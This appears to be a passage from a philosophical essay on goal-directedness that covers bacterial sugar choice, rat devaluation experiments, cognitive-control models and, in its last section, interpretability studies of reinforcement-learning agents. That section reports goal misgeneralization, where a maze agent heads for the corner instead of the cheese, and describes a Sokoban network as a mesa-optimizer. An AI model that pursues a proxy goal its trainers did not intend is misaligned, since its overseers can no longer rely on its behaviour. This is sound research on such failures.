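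Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, say that an organism is its organised components and "not something additional" with powers of its own. They also argue that most biological control is local, with controllers that exchange information and none in overall charge. Sugar choice fits this description, since the repressor responds to allolactose, CRP responds to cAMP, and no third controller selects between them. So we can assign the goal to the cell, as the organisational account does, and still explain the repressor's behaviour in purely causal terms.

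### Direction from a surrounding field

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) argue for field theory, the view that a goal-directed thing is always guided by a larger structure around it, called a field. A sunflower has mechanisms that turn its head, but by themselves they contain no information about where the sun is. The sunlight supplies that information, and because the light is all around the plant, it can bring the flower back into line after an animal bends it. In the same way, a field that is present wherever a thing wanders can explain both its persistence and its plasticity.

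McShea and Babcock count some nonliving things as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl qualifies because gravity guides it, but only to a very small degree. Lee and McShea's paper also allowed for degrees. In McShea and Babcock's account, the degree depends on how many levels of guidance are nested inside each other and how many such systems work side by side. A dung beetle rolling its ball of dung in a straight line by the light of the Milky Way is much more goal-directed, because the starlight guides a nervous system that guides muscles, while other systems steer the beetle round obstacles and regulate its body.

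In a well-stirred flask, glucose and lactose have the same concentration everywhere, so they can't guide a cell to a place, and sugar choice at first seems an awkward case for the theory. But McShea and Babcock also apply the theory to embryos, where cells release chemicals that form large gradients and guide the development of those same cells. They say that "external" should always mean external to the thing that is guided. On that basis, the medium is a field for the cell, and the cAMP and allolactose inside the cell are a field for the *lac* genes, so the direction comes from outside the genes but not always from outside the bacterium.

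The main difficulty is that the same surroundings can guide different systems to different ends. If a cell with an AND gate and a cell with an OR gate are put in a medium without either sugar, only the one with the OR gate will make much β-galactosidase, so the medium can't explain the difference. McShea and Babcock can reply that they never meant the field to work alone, since they say that a sunflower's internal mechanisms produce the turn and the light supplies the information about which way to turn. That is reasonable, but it means that the field supplies the information and not the end, because what the cell does with the information depends on its binding sites.

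The theory also gives a low degree of goal-directedness to behaviour that hardly seems goal-directed. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne point out that organisms persistently tend to stay in contact with the ground, and ask whether this is a goal. McShea and Babcock would presumably say that it is, in about the same low degree as the ball's, and that the interesting question is how systems with more levels evolved from systems with fewer.

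Field theory is compatible with a goal-free description of the repressor because it appeals only to physical causes. McShea and Babcock deny that their explanations are purely mechanistic, arguing that the New Mechanists explain a system by what is inside it. But Winning's input–output relation already allows for conditions outside the controller. An explanation of sugar choice that includes the concentration of glucose in the medium is still just as mechanistic. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point about stem cells. The type of cell a stem cell becomes depends on signals from the surrounding tissue, so biologists extend the mechanism to include the tissue.

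### Goals in the behaviour of the whole

Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda defend an ecological account, in which a goal is a feature of an organism's overall behaviour in its surroundings. An organism has a repertoire of responses, and its situation offers affordances, which are features that help or hinder it. A goal is a state that the organism tends to reach and keep by using its repertoire to suit its affordances. Lactose is food only for an organism that can use it, so Fulda would count its value as food as a property of the bacterium and the sugar together.

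Fulda's 2017 essay *Natural Agency* motivates the ecological account with a dilemma about bacteria. If all agency requires thought, we must call a bacterium either an automaton or a thinker. Fulda rejects both options because bacteria adapt to their circumstances too well to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness of a thinking agent. The ecological account is meant to describe what lies between. Under it, we can say that *E. coli* switches to lactose in order to feed itself, without attributing to it any thoughts about sugar.

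A defender of closed-ended control can agree that bacteria lack open-ended responsiveness, since that is close to saying that their control is closed-ended. But the defender would object to calling them "mere" machines, because an automaton with a graded response to two signals, two stable states and a built-in order of preference for sugars may already be as adaptable as a bacterium.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda raises a second dilemma, between the organisational account and the ecological one. The organisational account locates agency among physical causes, but this turns teleological explanation into a kind of causal explanation. The ecological account preserves teleological explanation, but doesn't specify what physical arrangement produces agency. Fulda proposes using both accounts in turn. Biologists would first identify goal-directed behaviour by its pattern, then use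 closure of constraints to explain how a living thing produces that pattern.

Fulda compares this with viscosity. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how easily each flows without mentioning the molecules, and nobody thinks this makes viscosity unreal. Similarly, swimming cells and running cheetahs might share a pattern of pursuit that would not appear in a description of either mechanism.

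DiFrisco and Gawne's best objection to assigning goals to the whole organism is that too many goals fit its behaviour, as with the homing torpedo. A cell that uses glucose before lactose might have the goal of growing fast, making as few unnecessary proteins as possible, or staying alive. If we infer the goal only from the outcome and then use the goal to explain the outcome, we have explained nothing. DiFrisco and Gawne want some detectable feature of the organism, other than the results of its behaviour, that would show which goal it has.

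Fulda would reply that goal, repertoire and affordance form a set of concepts, as viscosity and density do, and that we can test them together by changing the circumstances. If the cell's goal is nourishment, then changing which action would nourish it should change what it does. Tests on *E. coli* give mixed results. Removing glucose leads the cell to use lactose, as the goal predicts. But adding IPTG leads it to express genes that won't nourish it, which we can predict from IPTG's binding to the repressor but not from the goal.

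Fulda also expects that if one pathway failed, an organism would bring in another from its repertoire. *E. coli* has several ways to feed itself, but if a mutation destroys its permease, it can take in hardly any lactose, and no other route makes up for the loss. The comparison with viscosity also has a weakness, because nobody can yet measure a bacterium's goal in one experiment and use it to predict the result of the next better than a good account of the mechanism would. A physicist can measure viscosity by dropping a ball through honey and then predict how fast the honey will flow through a pipe.

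The ecological account is compatible with a goal-free description of the repressor, because it treats the inside of the cell as a black box and Fulda accepts that some causal mechanism produces the behaviour. It conflicts with the stronger claim that the mechanistic explanation leaves nothing out. Fulda says that a mechanism explains why a response happened but not why a different one would have happened in other conditions. This seems wrong for the *lac* genes, since the measured relation covers conditions that the cell isn't in, including some where it responds badly. The relation doesn't provide a reason to put the feeding of bacteria and cheetahs in one category. Biologists may want such a category for other purposes, but they don't need it to explain the behaviour of either.

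### Whether mechanism and selection are enough

DiFrisco and Gawne think biologists don't need an additional account of whose goal is served. They criticise the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their opinion, mechanisms explain how such behaviour works and selection explains why it is usually useful. The only other kind of goal-directedness they recognise depends on mental representations, which perhaps very few kinds of animal have.

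The *lac* operon is one of their examples. They prefer to describe it as a system with more than one stable state, which sugars move from one state to another, rather than say that the bacterium makes a decision in pursuit of its goals. Their description leads to models that biologists can test. They add that if the ability to switch between states were enough for agency, Bénard's rolling currents would also be agents, because the currents can change from one pattern to another.

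They treat useless responses as by-products of selection. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes or car bonnets, apparently because they mistake them for water, and looking like water used to be a reliable sign of it. IPTG triggers a similarly useless response in *E. coli*. In nature, a molecule that loosens the *lac* repressor is likely to come from a sugar the cell can use, so selection could favour cells that responded to the molecule without also favouring a check for the sugar itself.

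DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that the whole organism can cause what its parts do. To test whether something affects the *lac* genes, an experimenter changes it and observes the result. One can change the repressor, the cAMP or the temperature of the cell, but nobody can change the whole cell while leaving all its parts and properties as they were. This is a strong argument against treating the organism as an extra cause. It doesn't count against Bechtel and Bich, who appeal to how the parts are organised, because an experimenter can change that organisation. For example, moving the repressor's binding site to a different gene changes what the same repressor controls.

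In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. Ball treats agency as something for biologists to explain, not as a rival to explanations by mechanism and selection. Nobody objects to the concept of photosynthesis on the grounds that absorbing light and moving electrons already explain it. Ball also thinks that selection explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suggest. Hunger evolved because it was useful, but biologists can't infer from this how a brain produces hunger or what a hungry fox will do when it also has young to protect. "Evolution introduces goals," Ball writes, and biologists still have to find out how organisms pursue them.

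DiFrisco and Gawne have a good reply to the first point, because they criticise only people who say that agency can't be explained by mechanisms or selection, and Ball agrees that some people do say this. On the second point they agree with Ball more than the dispute suggests, since they too use mechanisms to explain behaviour. The remaining question is whether "agency" is a useful name for what foxes and bacteria have in common. "Photosynthesis" is a useful name because the processes it covers share a good deal of chemistry. Ball hopes that a theory of agency will show how organisms rank their immediate goals and settle conflicts between them. In *E. coli*, part of the answer for sugars is that IIA blocks permease while glucose is coming in, and it isn't clear that knowing this would help explain a fox's behaviour.

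One of Ball's examples also shows why the mechanism has to be established first. Ball says that a phage tracks a bacterium much as a fox tracks a hare. A white blood cell does crawl after bacteria by following chemicals, but phages are viruses that can't propel themselves, and they drift until they bump into a bacterium. An observer who saw a phage drift after a bacterium might mistake this for pursuit.

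Ball's version of agency and DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism are equally compatible with a goal-free description of the *lac* repressor, because on both views molecules explain the repressor's behaviour. But DiFrisco and Gawne go too far when they say that biological goal-directedness *is* adaptation. Selection has not yet had time to act on a newly mutated promoter, but a cell that carries it may still reach the same level of β-galactosidase from different starting points. The cell's behaviour can therefore be goal-directed without being an adaptation.

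## Rats that stop working for a devalued food, and goals represented in the brain

DiFrisco and Gawne wanted a detectable feature of an organism, apart from the results of its behaviour, that would show which goal it has. Experiments on rats come close to providing one. A rat that presses a lever for food might press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. The rat would press in either case while the food is attractive, so psychologists make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still presses.

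Psychologists call lever pressing a goal-directed action if an expectation of the outcome guides it, and a habit if a stimulus triggers it regardless of the outcome's value. This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one that covers thermostats and bacteria. A rat that presses from habit still reaches the lever from any corner of its box and gets fed, so its behaviour is goal-directed in the broad sense.

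### Changing the food but not the lever

In an outcome devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly feed it pellets away from the lever and inject it afterwards with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it eats far fewer pellets. Finally, they give it the lever again and count its presses, which now produce nothing.

Experimenters leave out the food in the final test because a rat with only a habit could otherwise learn to press less, as each press would bring something nasty. Without food, the rat never experiences a press followed by a nasty pellet. If it still presses less than a comparable rat that has no aversion to the pellets, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. Some state inside the rat therefore stands for the pellets, and changing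 the value attached to that state changes what the rat does.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported this effect in 1981. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes two experiments in which rats earned 50 pellets at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets then pressed less in the test without food. The comparison rats had also received pellets and been made ill, but at separate times, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats with the aversion didn't stop pressing completely, and Adams and Dickinson suspected their remaining presses were habitual.

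Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s make it unlikely that illness had only made the box or the lever itself less attractive. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned pellets and the other sugar solution. After he paired one food with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. The lever and chain were in the same box, so the rats must have remembered which action produced which food.

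### Tasting the food again

Illness doesn't always change the value of a food straight away. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after their only session with sugar. The other half received it six hours later, when it had much less effect on how they valued the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the other group, but performed the first action just as often.

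In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it made them perform the first action less, but not the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes are involved. An action close to the food is under Pavlovian influence, meaning learned associations with the food affect it directly. An action further from the food depends on a value that the rat learns by tasting the food and finding it unpleasant.

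So a rat may respond less without knowing what its action achieves. The best evidence for such knowledge comes from actions some way from the food or from choices like those Rescorla offered. The result also shows that a rat can keep working for a drink it is about to find disgusting, because it hasn't tasted the drink since falling ill.

### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams tested whether long practice turns lever pressing into a habit. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, one per press. After devaluation, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than their controls, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, both devalued groups pressed less than the controls, so the heavily trained rats had learned to dislike the pellets but hadn't used this knowledge in the earlier test. Like Fabre's wasp, which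 sealed an empty burrow, they had continued a routine after it stopped being useful.

Nelson also describes Adams's attempts to find out which part of long training matters, and a 1983 experiment by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams that compared two reward schedules.

| Training | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|
| 100 pellets for 100 presses | Yes |
| 500 pellets for 500 presses | No |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
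| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| 100 pellets earned by pressing, and many more given free | No |
| Pellets after a varying number of presses (ratio schedule) | Yes |
| Pellets for the first press after a varying delay (interval schedule) | No |

The number of presses can't be the whole explanation, since rats that made 500 presses over two days were still sensitive to devaluation. The schedule may matter because it affects what the rat can learn about its own pressing. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses 30 times a minute earns three times as many pellets as one that presses 10 times. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, both rats earn about one a minute, and neither has much chance to notice that pressing makes a difference.

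Another test changes what the action causes. In 1998 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then supplied sugar solution at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the lever that delayed the sugar less often than the other. Rats that had earned 360 pellets on each lever pressed the two equally. Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to the value of its outcome and to whether it causes that outcome. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal relation. Devaluation alone shows that a state representing the food affects pressing.

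The effect of long training hasn't always replicated. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla trained rats moderately on one action and extensively on another, and found in 1985 that devaluation reduced both equally. In 1988 they found that extra training made rats more sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson and colleagues replied that rats with several actions and foods keep noticing that what they do affects what they get. That may explain those results, but there are other exceptions. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats as a group were insensitive to devaluation after both early and extended training, so they showed no shift from action to habit. In *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions*, normal mice remained sensitive to devaluation even on an interval schedule, though less so than on a ratio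 schedule.

The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to whether an animal is acting from habit, so researchers have to test for it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, once after it had drunk its fill of the flavour it had worked for and once after it had drunk another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Nelson found that habits appeared as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing, and that changing the schedule or the size of the reward made even heavily trained rats sensitive to the food's value again. So a rat that presses from habit may still be able to act on the food's value.

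### Two regions of the striatum

Damage to parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, can remove one kind of control and leave the other. The dorsomedial striatum lies nearer the middle of the brain and the dorsolateral striatum nearer the side. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* reviews experiments by Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton, Bernard Balleine and others. Rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum, or with disrupted dopamine signalling there, still respond to the value of the food after training that would normally produce a habit. Rats need the dorsomedial striatum to learn and perform goal-directed actions, so those with damage there press as if from habit.

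If only one of these lesions had changed the result, the damage might just have made the rats slower or less able to learn. That explanation is much less plausible when damage to neighbouring regions has opposite effects.

Newer experiments support the separation but also complicate it. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, researchers inflamed part of the substantia nigra, which supplies dopamine to the striatum. This blocked habit learning, but the rats could still learn which of two levers produced which food, and after eating their fill of one food, they favoured the lever that produced the other. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that inflaming the dorsomedial striatum prevented rats from forming habits on an interval schedule. Destroying this region has the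 opposite effect, so the inflammation must have changed how the region worked without simply switching it off.

Brain areas outside the striatum are also involved. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, intact mice pressed less for a devalued food in a setting where they had trained on a ratio schedule, but not in one where they had trained on an interval schedule. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, pressed just as much in both settings. Both groups had eaten the same amount beforehand, so fullness doesn't explain the difference between them. However, the evidence that the intact mice treated the two settings differently was borderline (p = 0.05).

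### Stored values and values worked out from consequences

Computer scientists have two methods for choosing actions, one resembling habit and the other resembling goal-directed action. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth, and uses these to calculate an action's value when needed.

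Suppose a rat gets a pellet from half its lever presses and sugar solution from half its chain pulls. A pellet is worth 10 to the rat and a drink of the solution is worth 6. After enough practice, the model-free learner has stored values of about 5 for the lever and 3 for the chain. The model-based learner gets the same values by multiplying 0.5 by 10 and 0.5 by 6. Illness then reduces a pellet's worth to 0.

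| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, before illness | 5 | 3 | Lever |
| Model-based, before illness | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Lever |
| Model-free, after illness | 5 | 3 | Lever |
| Model-based, after illness | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Chain |

The lever's stored value doesn't change during the illness because the rat isn't pressing the lever at the time. The learner also has no record that this value, 5, came from pellets, so it can't connect the lever with the nasty taste.

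A model-free rat will eventually stop pressing in a test without food. If each unrewarded press reduces the stored value by a tenth, the lever's value falls from 5 to 2.95 after five presses, below the chain's value of 3. But this happens whether or not the pellets have made the rat ill, so only a comparison with rats that still like the pellets can show that the outcome's value matters.

A real rat may use both methods at once, which would explain why some pressing continues after devaluation. The numbers also leave out much, such as how a rat handles a long sequence of actions. But they show why storing an outcome's identity gives an animal an ability that storing only the action's value doesn't.

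### A goal as part of the mechanism

A state that stands for pellets can be a part of the rat like any other. Training connects it to the lever, tasting the pellets changes its value, and it affects how often the rat presses. These are ordinary causes and effects, and each happens before what it helps to explain. So "the rat pressed less because it no longer wanted the pellets" can belong to a mechanistic explanation, if that explanation meets Winning's condition and includes how the goal comes to guide the rat.

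For rats, biologists can meet this condition in outline. They know which experiences change the value of the food, which brain regions the guidance depends on, and what calculation would produce the observed choices. They know much less about which patterns of activity stand for pellets, or how neurons combine the value of the food with the chance of getting it, so the explanation is much less complete than the one for *E. coli*'s adaptation. Biologists can still look for the missing details, and none of them requires a part that simply recognises what is best.

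The rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again help to show that a rat acts on its representation of how good the food is, which can be out of date. If these rats had selected actions because they were appropriate, they should have stopped working for the sugar as soon as it became unpleasant to them. Instead they continued until tasting it had changed the stored value.

A system can therefore represent a goal without having open-ended control, as a satellite navigation system does when it stores a destination. The model-based rat responds sensibly to a change that a rat acting out of habit would not adjust to, but it does so only because the change altered one of the values in its calculations.

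### A brain region that selects the best amount of control

People also have to decide how hard to concentrate. In the Stroop task, a person sees a word such as "red" in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so well practised that naming the colour takes effort. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2013, in *The Expected Value of Control*, that the brain chooses how much effort to make by weighing the likely benefits against the cost. For a control signal s, which specifies what to concentrate on and how strongly, the expected value is

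EVC(s) = Σ P(outcome | s, situation) × value(outcome) − cost(s).

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, and a person is right 50 per cent of the time with no effort, 80 per cent with moderate effort and 95 per cent with great effort. Subtracting 0, 1 and 3 points for the effort gives expected values of 5, 7 and 6.5, so moderate effort is best. If a correct answer earns 30 points, the expected values become 15, 23 and 25.5, and great effort is best. This explains why people may try harder when more is at stake. According to the theory, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline towards the front of the brain, chooses the signal, and other regions, including the lateral prefrontal cortex, carry it out.

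The homunculus objection is that the theory puts a little person in the head. Psychologists wanted to explain how people are able to concentrate sensibly, and the theory's explanation seems to be that a part of the brain, the cingulate cortex, makes sensible decisions about concentrating. If the cingulate cortex selects the best signal because it is the best, the theory attributes the person's ability to that part of the brain without explaining it.

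The equation partly answers this objection by specifying exactly which quantities matter. But it can be read in the same two ways as the claim that a module in *E. coli* "optimises" sensitivity. It may describe the best choice, or a calculation that the region performs. The second reading is hard to accept literally. If a person could direct effort in ten ways, at five strengths each, there would be nearly ten million combinations to evaluate. Evaluating them would also take effort, and something would have to decide how much effort to put into that.

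### Replacing the chooser with a learned mapping

An older theory, proposed by Botvinick and colleagues in 2001, doesn't need a chooser. In this theory, the cingulate cortex detects conflict between responses, as when "red" and "green" are both active, and that conflict increases control on the next trial. This negative feedback needs no more intelligence than a thermostat has. It explains why people tend to handle a conflicting word better just after another one. But feedback from conflict alone can't explain why somebody would try harder for 30 points than for 10 before any conflict has occurred.

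In *Rational Metareasoning and the Plasticity of Cognitive Control* (2018), Falk Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues proposed a model in which the brain learns to predict the value of a control signal from features of the situation, such as the colour of a word. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. After each attempt, the brain compares the prediction with the reward it received minus a penalty for effort, and adjusts the weights. It tends to use the signal with the highest predicted value. The brain doesn't need a list of every possible outcome, and the learning rule can stay fixed while the weights change.

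A learned mapping should produce predictable errors when familiar features appear in new combinations. Laura Bustamante and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* (2021). On each trial, people chose between naming the colour and reading the word, and only one earned a reward. They learned which colours and words signalled that colour naming would be rewarded. The researchers then combined colours and words that had signalled colour naming, but now rewarded reading the word. People still tended to name the colour, which was harder and earned them less.

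The learned mapping predicts this result, which is difficult to explain if a part of the brain just selects the best amount of control. The mapping still contains a step that picks the highest value, and that step could sound like a smaller homunculus. Dennett's general answer is that a homunculus is a problem only if it has all the abilities it was supposed to explain. Neurons that inhibit each other until the most active group suppresses the rest can pick the larger of two signals without understanding what either is for. The reward also has to be something the brain can detect, like the sweet taste in the earlier lever-pressing example.

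### What a goal representation contains

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) consider what an internal state must be like to represent a goal. They argue that goals guide rational behaviour and combine with each other and with new knowledge. They treat devaluation as a test of whether an animal can combine a goal with new knowledge. To test whether it can combine goals with each other, they imagine a rat that knows one route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals, it would work out a new route that collected all three. A rat could pass a devaluation test and still fail this one, so researchers would learn more about what the rat represents by using both.

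Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal representation from its meaning. The numbers 10 and 6 in the earlier example mean nothing by themselves, because a rat with values of 20 and 12 would make the same choices. They express a preference between courses of action. Some preferences can't take this numerical form if each reward depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a rat visits two rooms in turn, each with a left and a right lever, and its goal is to press the same side in both. The rewards are L₁ and R₁ in the first room and L₂ and R₂ in the second. The two matching sequences earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two mismatched ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the matching sequences can't both earn more than both of the mismatched ones. To pursue this goal, the rat would need something more, such as a memory of which side it pressed first.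 A 2021 theorem by Abel and colleagues shows that every finite environment of a standard type has some goal that such rewards can't express.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether the brain has one part that represents facts and another that represents their value. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A hungry rat can treat two routes as the same if they are equally likely to lead to food. When it is thirsty, it may have to distinguish them because only one passes water. On this account, the goal helps to determine which situations the rat represents as different. Rescorla's results fit a simpler account, in which the rat remembers which action earns which food and the value of a food can change separately. But his test couldn't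 show whether the rats also began to group situations differently after the illness, so it doesn't rule out the proposal.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from self-maintenance instead, and treat goals as temporary attractors in the way an organism's movements and sensations affect each other. This might describe a rat approaching a lever very well. But to explain devaluation, the account must also explain how tasting a pellet with no lever present changes what the rat later does with the lever but not what it does with the chain. Something in the rat must keep track of which action produces pellets and apply the effect of the new taste to that action. Whatever does this guides the rat because of its connection with a particular outcome, so it would be hard to deny that it represents the outcome, even if it is an attractor.

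## A neural network trained to find cheese in a maze

Neuroscientists can't yet identify the pattern of activity that represents pellets in a rat's brain, let alone change it to represent something else. Researchers can try this with an artificial neural network, because anyone with a copy of the network can read and change its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that define the simple arithmetic the network applies, layer by layer, to an input such as a picture. The activations are the results of that arithmetic for a particular input.

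### Cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. At each step, the network received a picture of the maze and assigned a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying still. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to make actions that led to a reward more likely. The only reward came from reaching the cheese. The layout of the maze varied, but the cheese was always in the top right corner.

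When Langosco and colleagues later put the cheese in random places, the network still found its way through new mazes, but it went to the top right corner rather than to the cheese. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one used to train it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the game with simpler mazes, attributes the idea for such a test to Evan Hubinger in 2019.

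The network's behaviour in training fitted "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" equally well, just as a torpedo's path fits both the ship and its propeller as the target. Both earned the same points, so the reward didn't favour either. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and only the picture and the weights determine its next move. The reward explains how the weights got their values, much as selection explains the constants in a wasp's rule.

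More varied training changes the result. During training, the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner. As this region grew, the networks became better at finding cheese elsewhere, though they still favoured the corner until the region was quite large. In a similar game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network much more likely to collect it.

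In the coin game, a network that runs to the right-hand end might be heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the network went through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that had estimated future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

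### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these networks, which has about 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the route to it split from the route to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them.

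Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork were enough to predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the length of the walk. This suggests that the network is more likely to go to cheese that is close in the picture, even if a wall makes the walk long.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in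 the same place.

They could also redirect the network by hand. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese, though this worked better for some places than others. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step that the network would follow the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. At a steady 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete only about 3 in 100 ten-step paths without a pause or wrong turn, though it might still arrive later. Putting real cheese in the square worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese that they hadn't found.

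Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations. The channels are closer to goal representations than the arms of Watt's governor are, because they stand for a place the mouse may be heading for rather than its current position. But a false perception of cheese would have the same effect as a new goal, and another of their experiments favours the perception explanation. They calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference had no effect, although one might expect it to strengthen the pursuit of cheese if it set how much the cheese was worth.

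Psychologists can make a rat dislike pellets without hiding them, but nobody has found a part of the maze network that allows the equivalent change. It therefore seems safest to say that the channels represent where the cheese is, and that the weights in later layers make that place a target.

### Networks that plan in Sokoban

The maze network may only respond to what is in the picture. Later work found more than this inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the networks' design in 2019. It repeats its calculation several times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next. The training is model-free, meaning the networks aren't given a model of the game to plan with.

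Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at each square whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the researchers made the player wait for five steps at the start.

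A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. They then altered the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random alterations of a similar size worked in 4 to 34 per cent of cases.

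*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that such a network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of how the network makes the plan. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the memory in these 59 channels cut the share of levels the network solved by 58 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by about 10 per cent.

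The network's weights build a route from both ends, extending a path forwards from the box and backwards from the target, one square at a time. A wall produces negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that another path can grow. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The network usually chooses the shortest path, which is also the best, since it lost 0.1 points for every step in training. But Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path channels that measures length. The network favours shorter paths because they usually join up sooner. To check this, they gave it two unfinished paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activations were stronger. When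 they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

An experiment rules out the explanation that the network takes the short path because it is shorter. Someone who had only watched ordinary games might have given that explanation, and laboratory X gave one of the same kind for its Weber's law module. The researchers did alter the network's memory, which can lead even a good reasoner to make mistakes. But both paths were there to compare, and a system that compared their lengths would have chosen the one with 7 squares.

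Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. Whether or not that label is right, the network meets more of the requirements for representing a goal than the maze network is known to meet. Some of its channels mark the targets, others mark the moves that would bring a box there, and changing the marked moves changes what the player does. It works out routes in advance even though it was trained with a model-free method, so the way a system learned is a poor guide to what it represents.

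### Attributing goals from behaviour

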